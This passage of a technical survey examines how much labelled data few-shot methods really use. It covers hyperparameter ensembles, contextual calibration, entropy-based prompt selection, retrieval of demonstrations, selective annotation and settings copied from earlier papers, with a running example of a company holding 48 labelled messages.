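Here gᵢ(x) is the list of class scores for image x from the classifier with setting i, and N is the number of settings. The class with the highest average wins. With one labelled image per class, averaged over 50 tasks, they found these accuracies in per cent:

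| | Satellite photos | Aircraft photos |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of nine settings | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Average of nine settings | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Best of nine settings | 71.0 | 61.9 |
| Ensemble over learning rates | 70.2 | 63.4 |
| Ensemble over learning rates and training lengths | 70.7 | 63.3 |

On the satellite photos, the ensemble scored within a percentage point of the best setting, even though three of the nine settings scored below 46%. Presumably the poor classifiers make scattered errors while the good ones tend to agree. On the aircraft photos, the ensemble beat every individual setting.

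Cross-validation could not have done this, because one image per class leaves nothing to hold out. Luo and colleagues found that with slightly more images, five-fold cross-validation did worse than the settings that were best on average for the data set.

The ensemble works only if the grid includes some good settings. Luo and colleagues centred their grid on the best settings for a separate labelled data set, then multiplied and divided the learning rates by five. So this method also uses labels from elsewhere, but it depends on them less. Accuracy hardly changed when they used a factor of three or ten instead of five. The main drawback is computation, because their full grid requires 27 rounds of fine-tuning per task and each new image has to go through 27 classifiers.

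Averaging over settings doesn't remove the variation that comes from which examples are labelled. With one labelled satellite photo per class, the same model's accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80%, depending on the photos it learned from. Many earlier papers reported results from one to three random samples of labelled examples. FewTrans uses 600 tasks per data set, with at most ten labelled images per class, and scores every method with the same kind of ensemble. On FewTrans, eight ways of fine-tuning one model had average accuracies between 81.0% and 82.3%, each with a margin of error of about one point. Ten pretrained models, all fine-tuned in the same way, ranged from 68.9% to 85.3%. For a developer with few labels, choosing a good model probably matters far more than choosing a fine-tuning method.

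### Correcting bias with an empty input

A prompt often fails because it pushes the model towards one label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three causes of this in GPT-3. The model favours labels frequent among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. In one sentiment task, three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one led the model to label nearly 90% of the test items negative.

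Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the push and divides it out. The developer runs the prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the message, and records the probability of each label. Every later prediction uses the ratio

score(y) = P(y | prompt, message) / P(y | prompt, "N/A")

and the label with the highest ratio wins. Suppose the empty message gets 50% for billing, 30% for fault and 20% for cancellation, and a real message gets 45%, 30% and 25%. The ratios are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.25, so the answer changes from billing to cancellation.

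With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration did not help where the model already did well. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

The method uses no labels for the new task, but Zhao and colleagues used some labels to design it. They averaged over three empty inputs because this combination did best on the news task, then reused it on the other tasks. Its news score is therefore tuned, and its other scores are multi-distribution. The tuning probably matters little, because on the news task without demonstrations, all nine choices of empty input they tried scored between 57.3% and 66.5%, compared with 48.5% without calibration.

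A bigger concern is that calibration assumes a good classifier gives every class equal probability when the input is empty. If only 1% of the company's messages are cancellations, the probability of a cancellation for an empty message should be well below one in three. Calibration would then tend to produce more false alarms.

"N/A" may also not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and the model leans towards "yes". Dividing by the resulting probabilities then adds a bias instead of removing one.

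Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, tested contextual calibration again on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. These are the changes in accuracy compared with no calibration, in points:

| Task | Texts per item | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, three classes | 2 | +3.4 | +12.8 |
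| Paraphrase | 2 | +3.7 | +5.2 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 2 | −3.2 | −5.8 |
| Entailment, two classes (RTE) | 2 | −2.9 | −4.3 |
| Word meaning (WiC) | 3 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Spam comments | 1 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Film-review sentiment | 1 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Abstracts written by AI | 1 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Average | | −1.3 | +0.8 |

Calibration made ten of the sixteen results worse. Matching "N/A" with "N/A" can't fully explain this, because results improved on two of the tasks with paired texts and got much worse on the spam task, which has a single text.

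Tan and colleagues chose the demonstrations for each query from thousands of labelled examples, so these are not few-shot scores, though every method had the same demonstrations. Another method, which estimates the bias from a batch of real unlabelled inputs, did better, with average gains of 2.4 and 1.4 points. Tan and colleagues' own method gained 4.6 and 3.5 points, but it needs training on labelled examples. On this evidence, developers using recent models shouldn't expect gains as large as GPT-3's, and they can't tell without labels whether calibration is helping.

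### Judging prompts by their answers

Calibration corrects a prompt, but it doesn't tell a developer which prompt to use. Some methods compare prompts by looking only at the pattern of the model's answers to unlabelled texts. They use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely:

H(p) = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

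Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, used entropy to choose the order of demonstrations. They had noticed that bad orders usually made the model give nearly every text the same label. Their procedure starts from four labelled examples, which have 24 possible orders. The model first sees the examples in each order and writes a new example of its own. Pooling these invented texts, without the labels the model gave them, produces an artificial development set. Every order then labels the whole set, and gets a score in one of two ways:

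- GlobalE is the entropy of the shares of texts that receive each label. It is high when the order produces a mixture of labels.
- LocalE is the average entropy of the model's probabilities for each text. It is high when the model is unsure about individual texts.

Lu and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring orders and reported their average accuracy. GlobalE gave an average relative improvement of 13% across eleven tasks and several model sizes, and LocalE gave 9.6%. On film reviews, GlobalE also did better than using two of the four examples in the prompt and the other two to choose an order. With GPT-2 XL, for example, GlobalE reached 81.8%, the split reached 71.4%, and an average order reached 66.8%.

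The benefit shrank with larger models. These are averages of the accuracies that Lu and colleagues reported for the eleven tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Average order | Orders chosen by GlobalE | Best four orders in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 61.8 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 80.6 | 81.7 | 84.2 |

GlobalE closed 59% of the gap for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The last column is somewhat too high because the same 256 examples were used both to pick the best orders and to score them. GlobalE avoids the extra labels that Li and colleagues needed in *Order Matters* to choose among 128 random orders. The company would have to sample orders too, because its 48 examples can be arranged in about 10⁶¹ ways.

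Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used a related measure to choose templates. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the text:

I = H( (1/N) Σᵢ P(Y | xᵢ) ) − (1/N) Σᵢ H( P(Y | xᵢ) )

P(Y | xᵢ) is the list of label probabilities for text i. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the single predictions, which is LocalE. A template scores well if the model is confident about each text but gives different answers to different texts. The measures can disagree, as in this made-up example with two messages, two classes and entropy in bits:

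| Prompt | Probability of billing | GlobalE | LocalE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, different answers | 90%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Confident, same answer | 90%, 90% | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Unsure, different answers | 55%, 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

LocalE gives its highest score to a prompt that leaves the model unsure of each answer, because Lu and colleagues took great confidence as a warning sign. Mutual information, the measure Sorensen and colleagues used, gives its highest score to a prompt that produces confident answers that differ across inputs. They expected confidence to be a good sign because they thought GPT-3's probabilities were roughly accurate. Their measure still penalises a prompt if the model confidently gives every input the same label.

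Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates for each of eight data sets and measured mutual information on 500 unlabelled examples. With the largest GPT-3, the template with the highest mutual information closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best one, and it was the best one on three data sets. Perez and colleagues' cross-validation closed 20–40% of the gap with five labelled examples, though on other tasks and with other prompts. Sorensen and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. With only a few examples, mutual information without labels chose better templates on average than accuracy with labels. With more examples, up to 256, accuracy often chose better ones.

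The method was weak on COPA and WiC, where almost no template did much better than guessing on any model. On these tasks, the method would have chosen a much worse template if the highest-scoring one had been removed. A safer option is to combine the five templates with the most mutual information. On seven of the eight data sets, this did at least as well as combining all 20, with a quarter of the computation.

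No measure of this kind can check whether an answer is right. If a template caused the model to answer "fault" for every billing message and "billing" for every fault, the mutual information would be just as high as for a perfect template. GlobalE also rewards an even mixture of labels, which suits the company poorly if cancellations are rare. Mutual information does too, but less strongly. But GlobalE needs only the model's answers, while the other measures and contextual calibration need the probabilities of the labels, which not every provider reveals.

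In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that learn image classification from a few labelled and many unlabelled images. The best program by test accuracy beat the best human-designed method in 8 of 12 settings, by up to 21.8 points. But performance fell by as much as 47% when the researchers instead chose a program using the feedback the agents had received, which came from a few held-out labels or from label-free measures.

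Lin and colleagues collected 16,977 such programs to study the problem. Label-free measures chose well on data that fitted their assumptions, but some of the measures that guided the agents correlated weakly or even negatively with accuracy. Where these measures failed, using extra labels to choose a program could help more than training on them. In the LAMP results on image classification, extra labelled images had helped more when used for training. The difference may arise because LAMP chose between mixtures of one model's layers, whereas the agents' programs differed widely, so a wrong choice among them reduced accuracy much more.

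### Validation data from elsewhere

A developer might also find free labelled data. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) searched a public collection of captioned images for each class name and used the results to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The results are noisy. For example, a search for "lemon" also found a yellow umbrella.

Using these images as an ordinary development set fails. The more the model adapts to its few training images, the worse it gets on the retrieved ones, so the best score always goes to the model before any fine-tuning. Accuracy on the training images has the opposite problem, since it keeps rising and favours the last version. Wang and colleagues combine the two. For each saved version t, they measure how far its accuracy on the training images lies above the lowest value in the run (Δ_train), and do the same for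 the retrieved images (Δ_ret). The score is the harmonic mean:

gF1 = 2 × Δ_train × Δ_ret / (Δ_train + Δ_ret)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% on the training images and 80% on the retrieved ones at the start, 80% and 74% after three passes over the training data, and 100% and 60% at the end. The gains are 0 and 20, then 20 and 14, then 40 and 0. The scores are 0, 16.5 and 0, so the middle version is chosen. A simple average of the two accuracies would have chosen the last one.

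With 16 labelled images for each ImageNet class, Wang and colleagues used this score to choose how many layers to fine-tune, and settled on the top four. Test accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 72.3% for fine-tuning all the layers, and was at most 0.1 points below the best result for any number of layers. The gain was larger on test images from other sources, such as sketches, where accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.8%. They also used ImageNet test accuracy to compare several ways of combining the two accuracies, so their ImageNet results are partly tuned on the test set.

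The approach assumes that a public source has labelled examples of the same classes. That is plausible for lemons, but the company is unlikely to find public messages that match its three categories. It might use another firm's labelled messages, which would make the result multi-distribution.

### How much perfect tuning could add

Choosing a setting is only worth the effort if better settings lead to much better results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, measured this for a common way of adapting models that link images and text. For each class, these methods mix two vectors of numbers:

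p = λμ + (1 − λ)t

The vector μ is the average of the class's labelled images, and t is the model's representation of the class name. The ratio λ sets how much weight the few images get relative to the name. Developers usually tune λ on extra labelled images, often on the test set.

The researchers compared several ways of setting λ, using ten data sets, five models and five numbers of shots. The textbook solution, which minimises the expected error of the mixed vector, is λ = g²/(g² + v), where g is the distance between t and the true average for the class, and v is the variance of μ. Classifiers with this ratio trailed those with the best ratio, chosen on the test set, by 8.5 points. Image vectors and text vectors lie far apart, so g is large and the formula puts nearly all the weight on the few images. But 78% of the squared distance is a shift that is the same for every class, which has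 little effect on which class is chosen.

Leave-one-out cross-validation on the labelled images worked much better. It came within 0.9 points of the ratio chosen on the test set, so even a perfect development set would have added less than a point. The researchers also tested two methods that train a simple classifier on the model's fixed features and need no validation data. These beat the mixture by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average, even when the mixture had the best possible ratio.

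This success for leave-one-out is consistent with the earlier failures. Here leave-one-out had only one number to set, and the underlying model never changed, so repeated fine-tuning added no randomness. It also had many more examples than "few-shot" suggests. One of the ten data sets, Food-101, has 101 classes, so four shots per class amount to 404 labelled images, whereas Perez and colleagues chose prompts using five examples in total.

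## Drawing demonstrations from a labelled pool

A developer with thousands of labelled examples can choose new demonstrations for each query, usually the examples that most resemble it. Researchers often call the results few-shot because the prompt stays short, but the score may depend on tens of thousands of labels.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval-based in-context learning has four steps:

1. A sentence encoder, a small pretrained model, turns the text of every labelled example into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
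2. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too.
3. A search program compares the query's embedding with the stored ones and picks the m closest examples.
4. These examples and their labels go into the prompt as demonstrations, and the language model labels the query.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose the company's encoder produced only two numbers per message, and a new message about a dead router got (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity would be 0.96 to a stored fault message at (0.6, 0.8), 0.80 to a billing message at (1, 0), and 0.60 to a cancellation message at (0, 1). With m = 2, the prompt would show the fault and billing messages. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the comparison works the same way.

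Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tested this procedure on GPT-3. In a first check on 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten closest examples in the prompt and 31% with the ten farthest. They then compared the closest examples with random ones on full data sets. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Labelled pool | Demonstrations per prompt | Random | Closest |
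|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 67,000 | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| Natural Questions | 79,000 | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| Web Questions | 3,400 | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA | 78,800 | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 |

On TriviaQA, the closest examples gave slightly worse results than random ones until Liu and colleagues switched to an encoder trained on other labelled tasks, which raised the score to 62.4%.

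On Natural Questions, accuracy with retrieved examples rose as the pool grew from 1,000 to 70,000 examples, while accuracy with random examples hardly changed. A larger pool is more likely to contain an example close to the query, and sometimes that example gives away the answer. For instance, one test question was which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan in Delhi copied, and a retrieved example contained almost the same question with its answer, the Persian style.

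### Training the search itself

A general-purpose encoder finds texts with similar meanings, which are not always the most helpful demonstrations. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever to find helpful ones. For each training example with text x and answer y, they collected 50 other training examples with answers similar to y. A language model then scored each candidate e by how likely it made the right answer:

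s(e) = P(y | e, x)

Training moved the embedding of x towards those of the five highest-scoring candidates and away from those of the five lowest-scoring ones.

They tested the retriever on three tasks that turn a sentence into a formal structure, such as a calendar command. BM25, a standard search method, ranks examples by the words they share with the query. These are the percentages of correct outputs from GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights:

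| Task | Labelled pool | Random | BM25 | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting questions into steps (BREAK) | 44,000 | 1.7 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
| Commands to an assistant (MTOP) | 16,000 | 7.3 | 52.9 | 64.2 |
| Calendar and similar requests (SMCalFlow) | 44,000 | 8.9 | 46.1 | 54.3 |

Much of the gain comes from finding an example whose answer the model can adapt. On MTOP, 84.5% of the model's outputs had the same structure as an example in the prompt, and 71.6% of these were correct, compared with 23.4% of the others. A method that searched only 200 random examples for each query scored 18.1% on MTOP, and Rubin and colleagues suggest that these were too few to include useful ones.

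### Which labels count

Each prompt shows only a few examples, but different queries call up different ones. If all N examples in the pool are equally likely to be chosen and each prompt shows m of them, the expected number of different examples used after q queries is

N × (1 − (1 − m/N)^q)

Suppose the company had labelled 5,000 messages and showed 8 in each prompt. After 1,000 queries, about 4,000 of the messages would have appeared in some prompt, and after 5,000 queries nearly all would have. Real queries tend to retrieve some examples more often than others, so the true number is lower, but it can still be large. *In-Context Learning on a Budget* (Berger, Baumel and Stanovsky, 2024) gave each of 1,000 test sentences five demonstrations from a full training set, so at most 5,000 different examples could appear. Its figures imply that about 4,400 appeared in a task of finding names, and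 about 2,800 in tasks of analysing grammar.

A general-purpose encoder uses only the texts, so the company could leave the pool unlabelled and label examples only when the search picks them. The label budget would then be the number of different examples used. But in the calculation above, the staff would label about 4,000 stored messages to classify 1,000 new ones, when they could label the 1,000 new messages instead. Labelling on demand saves work only if there are enough queries for the search to pick the same examples many times, and by then most of the pool may have labels.

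A trained retriever needs the whole pool's labels from the start, first to learn which examples help and then to use as demonstrations. Even examples that never appear in a prompt influence the search. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, a 2024 survey, lists several other methods that train a retriever on labelled data from the same domain. It also lists UPRISE, which trains its retriever on other domains, so UPRISE's results are multi-distribution in Perez and colleagues' terms.

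*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* introduces TopicK, which first runs the language model without demonstrations on every example in the pool and checks the answers against the labels to estimate which topics the model already handles well. It then favours demonstrations on topics where the model is weak. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), accuracy averaged over six tasks was 71.3% with random demonstrations, 77.8% with those closest to the test input and 80.2% with TopicK.

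The label budget of a retrieval method is therefore the whole labelled pool, plus any labels that its developers used to tune it.

### Comparison with models trained on the same pool

Anyone with a large pool could fine-tune a model on it, so the fair comparison for retrieval is a learner that has all the same labels. Liu and colleagues list some results of this kind for factual questions:

| Method | Natural Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA |
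|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random demonstrations | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3, closest demonstrations, best encoder on average | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 34.5 | 37.4 | 50.1 |
| T5, fine-tuned after extra pretraining | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with a search for documents | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |

Retrieval with GPT-3 beat both versions of T5, but GPT-3 is far larger, so the comparison does not show which use of the labels is better. RAG beat GPT-3 on two of the three tasks, helped by the documents it could search.

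On film reviews, a simple classifier built from many labels scored nearly as well without GPT-3 as with it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on the 67,000 labelled reviews, then classified each new review by a vote among the labels of the closest ones. This reached 92.5%, and adding GPT-3 raised it only to 93.4%. GPT-3 with random demonstrations scored 88.0%.

Rubin and colleagues compared their retriever only with other ways of choosing demonstrations. Their results show that it chooses well, but they don't show whether fine-tuning a model on the same 16,000 or 44,000 examples would work better. Bornschein and colleagues' experiments suggest that it might, because with about 150 examples, fine-tuning a model already worked much better than prompting the same model with demonstrations.

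### Pools with k examples per class

Retrieval can still be true few-shot if the pool holds only k examples per class. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, tested this on three intent-recognition tasks, including Banking77. A typical Banking77 example, reproduced in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), is "How long will my payment be pending?", labelled "pending card payment".

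The models they used first could read only about 2,000 tokens, enough for around 110 examples. That is too few for the 385 examples in Banking77's five-shot pool, so Milios and colleagues retrieved the 20 closest examples for each query. They compared this with methods that learned from exactly the same pool. The table gives accuracy in per cent with five examples per class:

| | Banking77 | HWU64 | CLINC150 |
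|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 77 | 64 | 150 |
| Labelled pool | 385 | 320 | 750 |
| Label of the single closest example | 78.4 | 69.9 | 82.5 |
| SetFit, a fine-tuned sentence encoder | 79.9 | 78.4 | 88.7 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.5 | 79.8 | 91.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights, with retrieval | 86.4 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights, with retrieval | 87.6 | 88.2 | 96.4 |

The smaller Llama 2 beat DeBERTa by 5.0 points on average. With ten examples per class, the lead shrank to 0.7 points, which fits the general pattern that fine-tuning gains more from extra labels. The larger Llama 2 kept a lead of about two points or more on every task. Because the models differ, the comparison can help someone choose a system, but it can't show which way of learning is better.

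Searching for the closest examples does more than narrow down the classes. When Milios and colleagues kept the same classes in the prompt but replaced the closest examples with others from those classes, accuracy on HWU64 fell.

The order of the demonstrations did depend on labelled data. They compared two orders and found that putting the most similar example last worked better on all three tasks. With OPT, an open model with 13 billion weights, this raised accuracy on Banking77 from 73.6% to 85.7%. Their main results include the scores for the better order, so they seem to have chosen it on the test questions. The choice was only between two options, and the larger Llama models gained only one to three points. Zhao and colleagues had already found that labels near the end of a prompt have more influence, so a developer could reasonably have chosen this order without any test labels.

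These pools are within the rules of true few-shot learning, but they are not small. Banking77's "5-shot" pool has eight times as many labels as the company's "16-shot" set, not counting the extra examples that must be labelled to get a balanced sample.

### Choosing which examples to label

A developer with a fixed budget for labelling can decide which texts people should label. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* that earlier work on retrieval hardly discussed the total cost of labelling. Their method, vote-k, selects unlabelled texts that are typical of many others but different from one another.

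The program links each text v to its 150 nearest neighbours. The score of a text u is then a sum over the unlabelled texts v that have u as a neighbour:

score(u) = Σᵥ 10^(−c(v))

where c(v) is the number of v's neighbours that the program has already chosen. A message near 40 others scores 40 if none of them has a chosen neighbour. A message near 200 others scores only 20 if each of them has one.

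Vote-k picks a tenth of the budget in this way, and people label these texts. The language model then uses them as demonstrations to predict labels for the remaining texts. Vote-k sorts those texts by the model's confidence, leaves out the most confident tenth, and fills the rest of the budget with texts from different confidence levels.

Su and colleagues tested budgets of 18 and 100 labels on ten tasks. Eighteen examples fit in one prompt, so no retrieval was necessary. Vote-k beat random choice by 5.8 points on average with 18 labels and by 5.2 points with 100. On six of the ten tasks, 18 examples chosen by vote-k were better than 100 random ones.

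A later study found much smaller gains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process*, tested vote-k as a baseline for a new method. Six of their tasks also appear in the earlier study, with the same language model (GPT-J, with 6 billion weights) and the same budget of 100 labels. These are vote-k's gains over random choice, in points:

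| Task | Su and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | +7.2 | −2.4 |
| Film-review sentiment, five classes | +8.8 | +0.4 |
| Entailment, three classes | +9.9 | +0.9 |
| Encyclopedia topics | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Entailment, two classes | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Choosing the right ending (HellaSwag) | +5.5 | −0.1 |
| Average | +6.5 | −0.5 |

Scores in the second study varied by several points between runs, so a difference between single runs means little, but the two studies' averages clearly differ. The studies may have used different prompts or samples. A company can't rely on the gain, because it disappeared when another team repeated the test.

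Wang and colleagues propose a method called LM-DPP, which chooses texts that the language model finds familiar and that differ from one another. They tested budgets of 16, 100, 300 and 800 labels. Averaged over nine tasks, these were the accuracies for the two smaller budgets:

| Model | Labels | Random | Vote-k | LM-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 60.3 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
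| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 16 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 100 | 67.3 | 68.5 | 69.7 |

LM-DPP has a setting, λ, that balances familiarity against variety. Wang and colleagues tried eight values on five tasks with GPT-J and 100 labels, and the results for λ = 0.6 match those in their main comparison. That value did best on average, beating random choice by 2.6 points, while the average gain across all eight values was only 0.8 points. A developer with no further labels would not know which value to use, though values near the middle of the range look like a safe guess.

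Berger and colleagues also found that random choice did about as well as vote-k and two simpler methods. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro on finding names, parsing sentences and tagging parts of speech, and no method was consistently the best. A pool of 220 labelled sentences for names and 138 for the two grammar tasks was enough to reach over 88% of the score with the full training set. However, people label every word in these sentences, so 220 sentences may require thousands of labels.

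A system can reach 88% of that score and still do poorly. With these small pools, GPT-4 reached 96% of the best published score for part-of-speech tagging, 67% to 78% for recognising names (depending on how the pool was chosen), and only 40% to 44% for parsing. The best published systems were trained on full data sets, so a fair comparison would train them on the same 138 or 220 sentences.

Su and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning at equal labelling budgets. A fine-tuned model needed 1,000 labels on HellaSwag and 800 on a dialogue task to match in-context learning with 18 or 100 labels chosen by vote-k. But the fine-tuned models were much smaller than those used for in-context learning, so part of the difference probably comes from pretraining.

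For the company, the evidence favours labelling a random sample. It takes no effort to choose, it does about as well as the alternatives in two of the three studies that compare it with vote-k, and it lets the company estimate how common each class is.

### The labels behind recent methods

Recent methods for selecting demonstrations often use pools of hundreds of examples, and sometimes further labels for tuning. *MarginSel* (Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) prompts the language model to list every label that might fit a text, then searches for labelled examples with the same list, on the theory that the model is likely to confuse them in the same way. Each prompt contains 2 to 10 demonstrations, drawn from pools of 443 examples for recognising distorted patterns of thinking, 850 for film-review sentiment and 1,050 for medical abstracts.

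They tuned one setting, the share of demonstrations chosen by this method instead of by similarity, on 221 labelled examples of the first task. Scores on that task may therefore depend on as many as 664 labels. The setting used for the other two tasks also depended on labels from the first. With Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, and 90% of the demonstrations chosen by the new method, F1 was 5.1 points higher than with random demonstrations, averaged over the three tasks and all prompt lengths. It was only 0.4 points higher than with choosing the closest examples, which needs no tuning. Most of the gain therefore came from having a few hundred examples to choose from.

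Purohit and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, search for good sets of five demonstrations and measure each set's accuracy on 20 labelled validation questions. Their program, CASE, uses a simple formula to predict the accuracy of untested sets from how similar their examples are to the validation questions, so it needs to test only the most promising sets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.8% with random demonstrations, 53.1% with examples retrieved by similarity and 79.9% with CASE. Retrieval by similarity did worse than random selection, perhaps because problems with similar stories can need different calculations.

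CASE puts five demonstrations in the finished prompt, but it searches the whole training set for them. On GSM8K, the search needed 480 runs of the language model. At 20 questions per set, that would be 24 sets of demonstrations, with at most 120 different examples. The ten sets that it finally shortlists could add another 50. If people labelled examples only when the search reached them, they would need at most 190 labels, including those for the validation questions, though each label is a full worked solution. Purohit and colleagues report the number of model runs but not the number of labels, and reporting both would help a developer with little data.

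At accuracy near 80%, a demonstration set's score on 20 validation questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. CASE reduces this error by testing promising sets repeatedly and learning from all the tests together. A version that tested each set once and kept the best reached 76.7% accuracy.

### When the whole pool fits in the prompt

Retrieval became popular when prompts could hold only a few examples, but they can now hold many more. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) calculates that a Llama model's context window fits 34 Banking77 episodes at 4,000 tokens, 74 at 8,000 and 1,673 at full length. An episode is a question with the model's answer and feedback on it. The full window would fit all 385 examples of the five-shot pool or all 770 of the ten-shot pool.

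As the prompt grows towards the size of the pool, selection must matter less. If a prompt shows m random examples from a pool of N, it contains on average 10 × m / N of the query's ten closest examples. Retrieval includes all ten as long as m is at least 10. The table gives the average number for random examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Pool of 385 | Pool of 67,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
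| 110 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| 385 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 1,600 | whole pool fits | 0.24 |

When the pool has only k examples per class, a long prompt can replace retrieval by including the whole pool. With tens of thousands of labelled examples, even 1,600 random demonstrations would usually include none of the ten closest to the test input, so retrieval should remain useful.

Adding more examples to a prompt may raise accuracy only slightly, or even lower it. Milios and colleagues also filled a 4,000-token prompt with as many examples as would fit, probably around 220. Compared with using 20 retrieved examples, this raised the larger Llama 2 model's accuracy by an average of 1.6 points over the three tasks and both pool sizes. The smaller model gained 0.6 points on average, but lost half a point on Banking77 with five examples per class.

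Ambati and colleagues likewise found that their selection method helped most in models with small context windows. They warn that it may be less useful for models that accept much longer prompts.

Longer prompts also cost more, but Purohit and colleagues point out that the provider can store the computation for the fixed part of a prompt and reuse it for every query. Retrieving different demonstrations for each query loses most of this saving. A fixed prompt with every labelled example may therefore be cheaper than its length suggests.

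The company's 48 messages fit into one prompt, so selection is unnecessary. The encoder could still sort them for each query so that the most similar message comes last. The label budget would be 48 either way.

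## Labelled data hidden in models, defaults and benchmarks

A developer can use only k labelled examples per class and no development set, and still report a score that depends on thousands of other labels. Someone else may have used those labels to train the model or to choose the settings the developer copies. The developer may also have tested earlier versions of the method on the same test set.

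### Settings copied from earlier papers

Suppose a researcher tests a method on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task and takes the learning rate and prompt from an earlier paper. If the earlier team chose those settings by their scores on SuperGLUE's development sets, the new result also benefits from the labels in those sets. Perez and colleagues rule this out and ask researchers to choose such settings again using only the few examples provided.

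The limit on labelled examples is hard to follow completely. Perez and colleagues tested prompt selection on three SuperGLUE tasks, using candidate prompts from the GPT-3 and PET papers, which had reported results on the same tasks. GPT-3's developers had tried several phrasings for one of these tasks, so labels may already have influenced the candidates.

Min and colleagues copied their hyperparameters from earlier work so that they would not need a development set. They also took their label words from Gao and colleagues, who had used several of the same data sets. They argued that a handful of labels is better used for training, and that cross-validation helps little with so few. The ADAPET results support this argument, since choosing its settings from 32 examples did no better than picking them at random. Min and colleagues also limited any unfair advantage by testing four sets of label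 words and reporting the average and the worst case.

A real user would also copy published settings. The company with 48 labelled messages would start from a published learning rate, so a score obtained without published defaults may underestimate what the company can achieve. But that learning rate would have been tuned on somebody else's task, so a researcher who copies a setting tuned on the benchmark itself gets a closer fit than the company could. Copying settings from other benchmarks is reasonable, and makes the result multi-distribution.

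A single copied setting carries only a few bits of information about the labels, but these can add up over a series of papers on one benchmark. Ten choices, each among 90 candidates, could pass on up to 65 bits, not far below the 76 bits in the labels of the company's 48 messages.

The best value for a setting can differ widely between data sets. Wu, Yu and Rus (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection*, studied which 128 questions a developer should use to fine-tune MedGemma, Google's open medical model. They tuned their method's one coefficient separately for five data sets. The best values were 0, 0.25, 24, 56 and 448, and they warn that no default is known to work on a new data set. Some of this spread is probably noise, since the development sets were as small as 63 questions. Anyone who reused 448 on the data set it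 was tuned for would still be using that data set's development labels.

To test for inherited labels, a researcher can trace each setting to the data used to choose it. If that data came from the benchmark being evaluated, its development labels belong in the label budget. If the source can't be found, the researcher can substitute a value chosen on other tasks and measure how far the score falls. The fall may be large for one language even if it is small on average, as it was for Azeri in Kann and colleagues' experiments.

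### Instruction tuning as earlier labelled training

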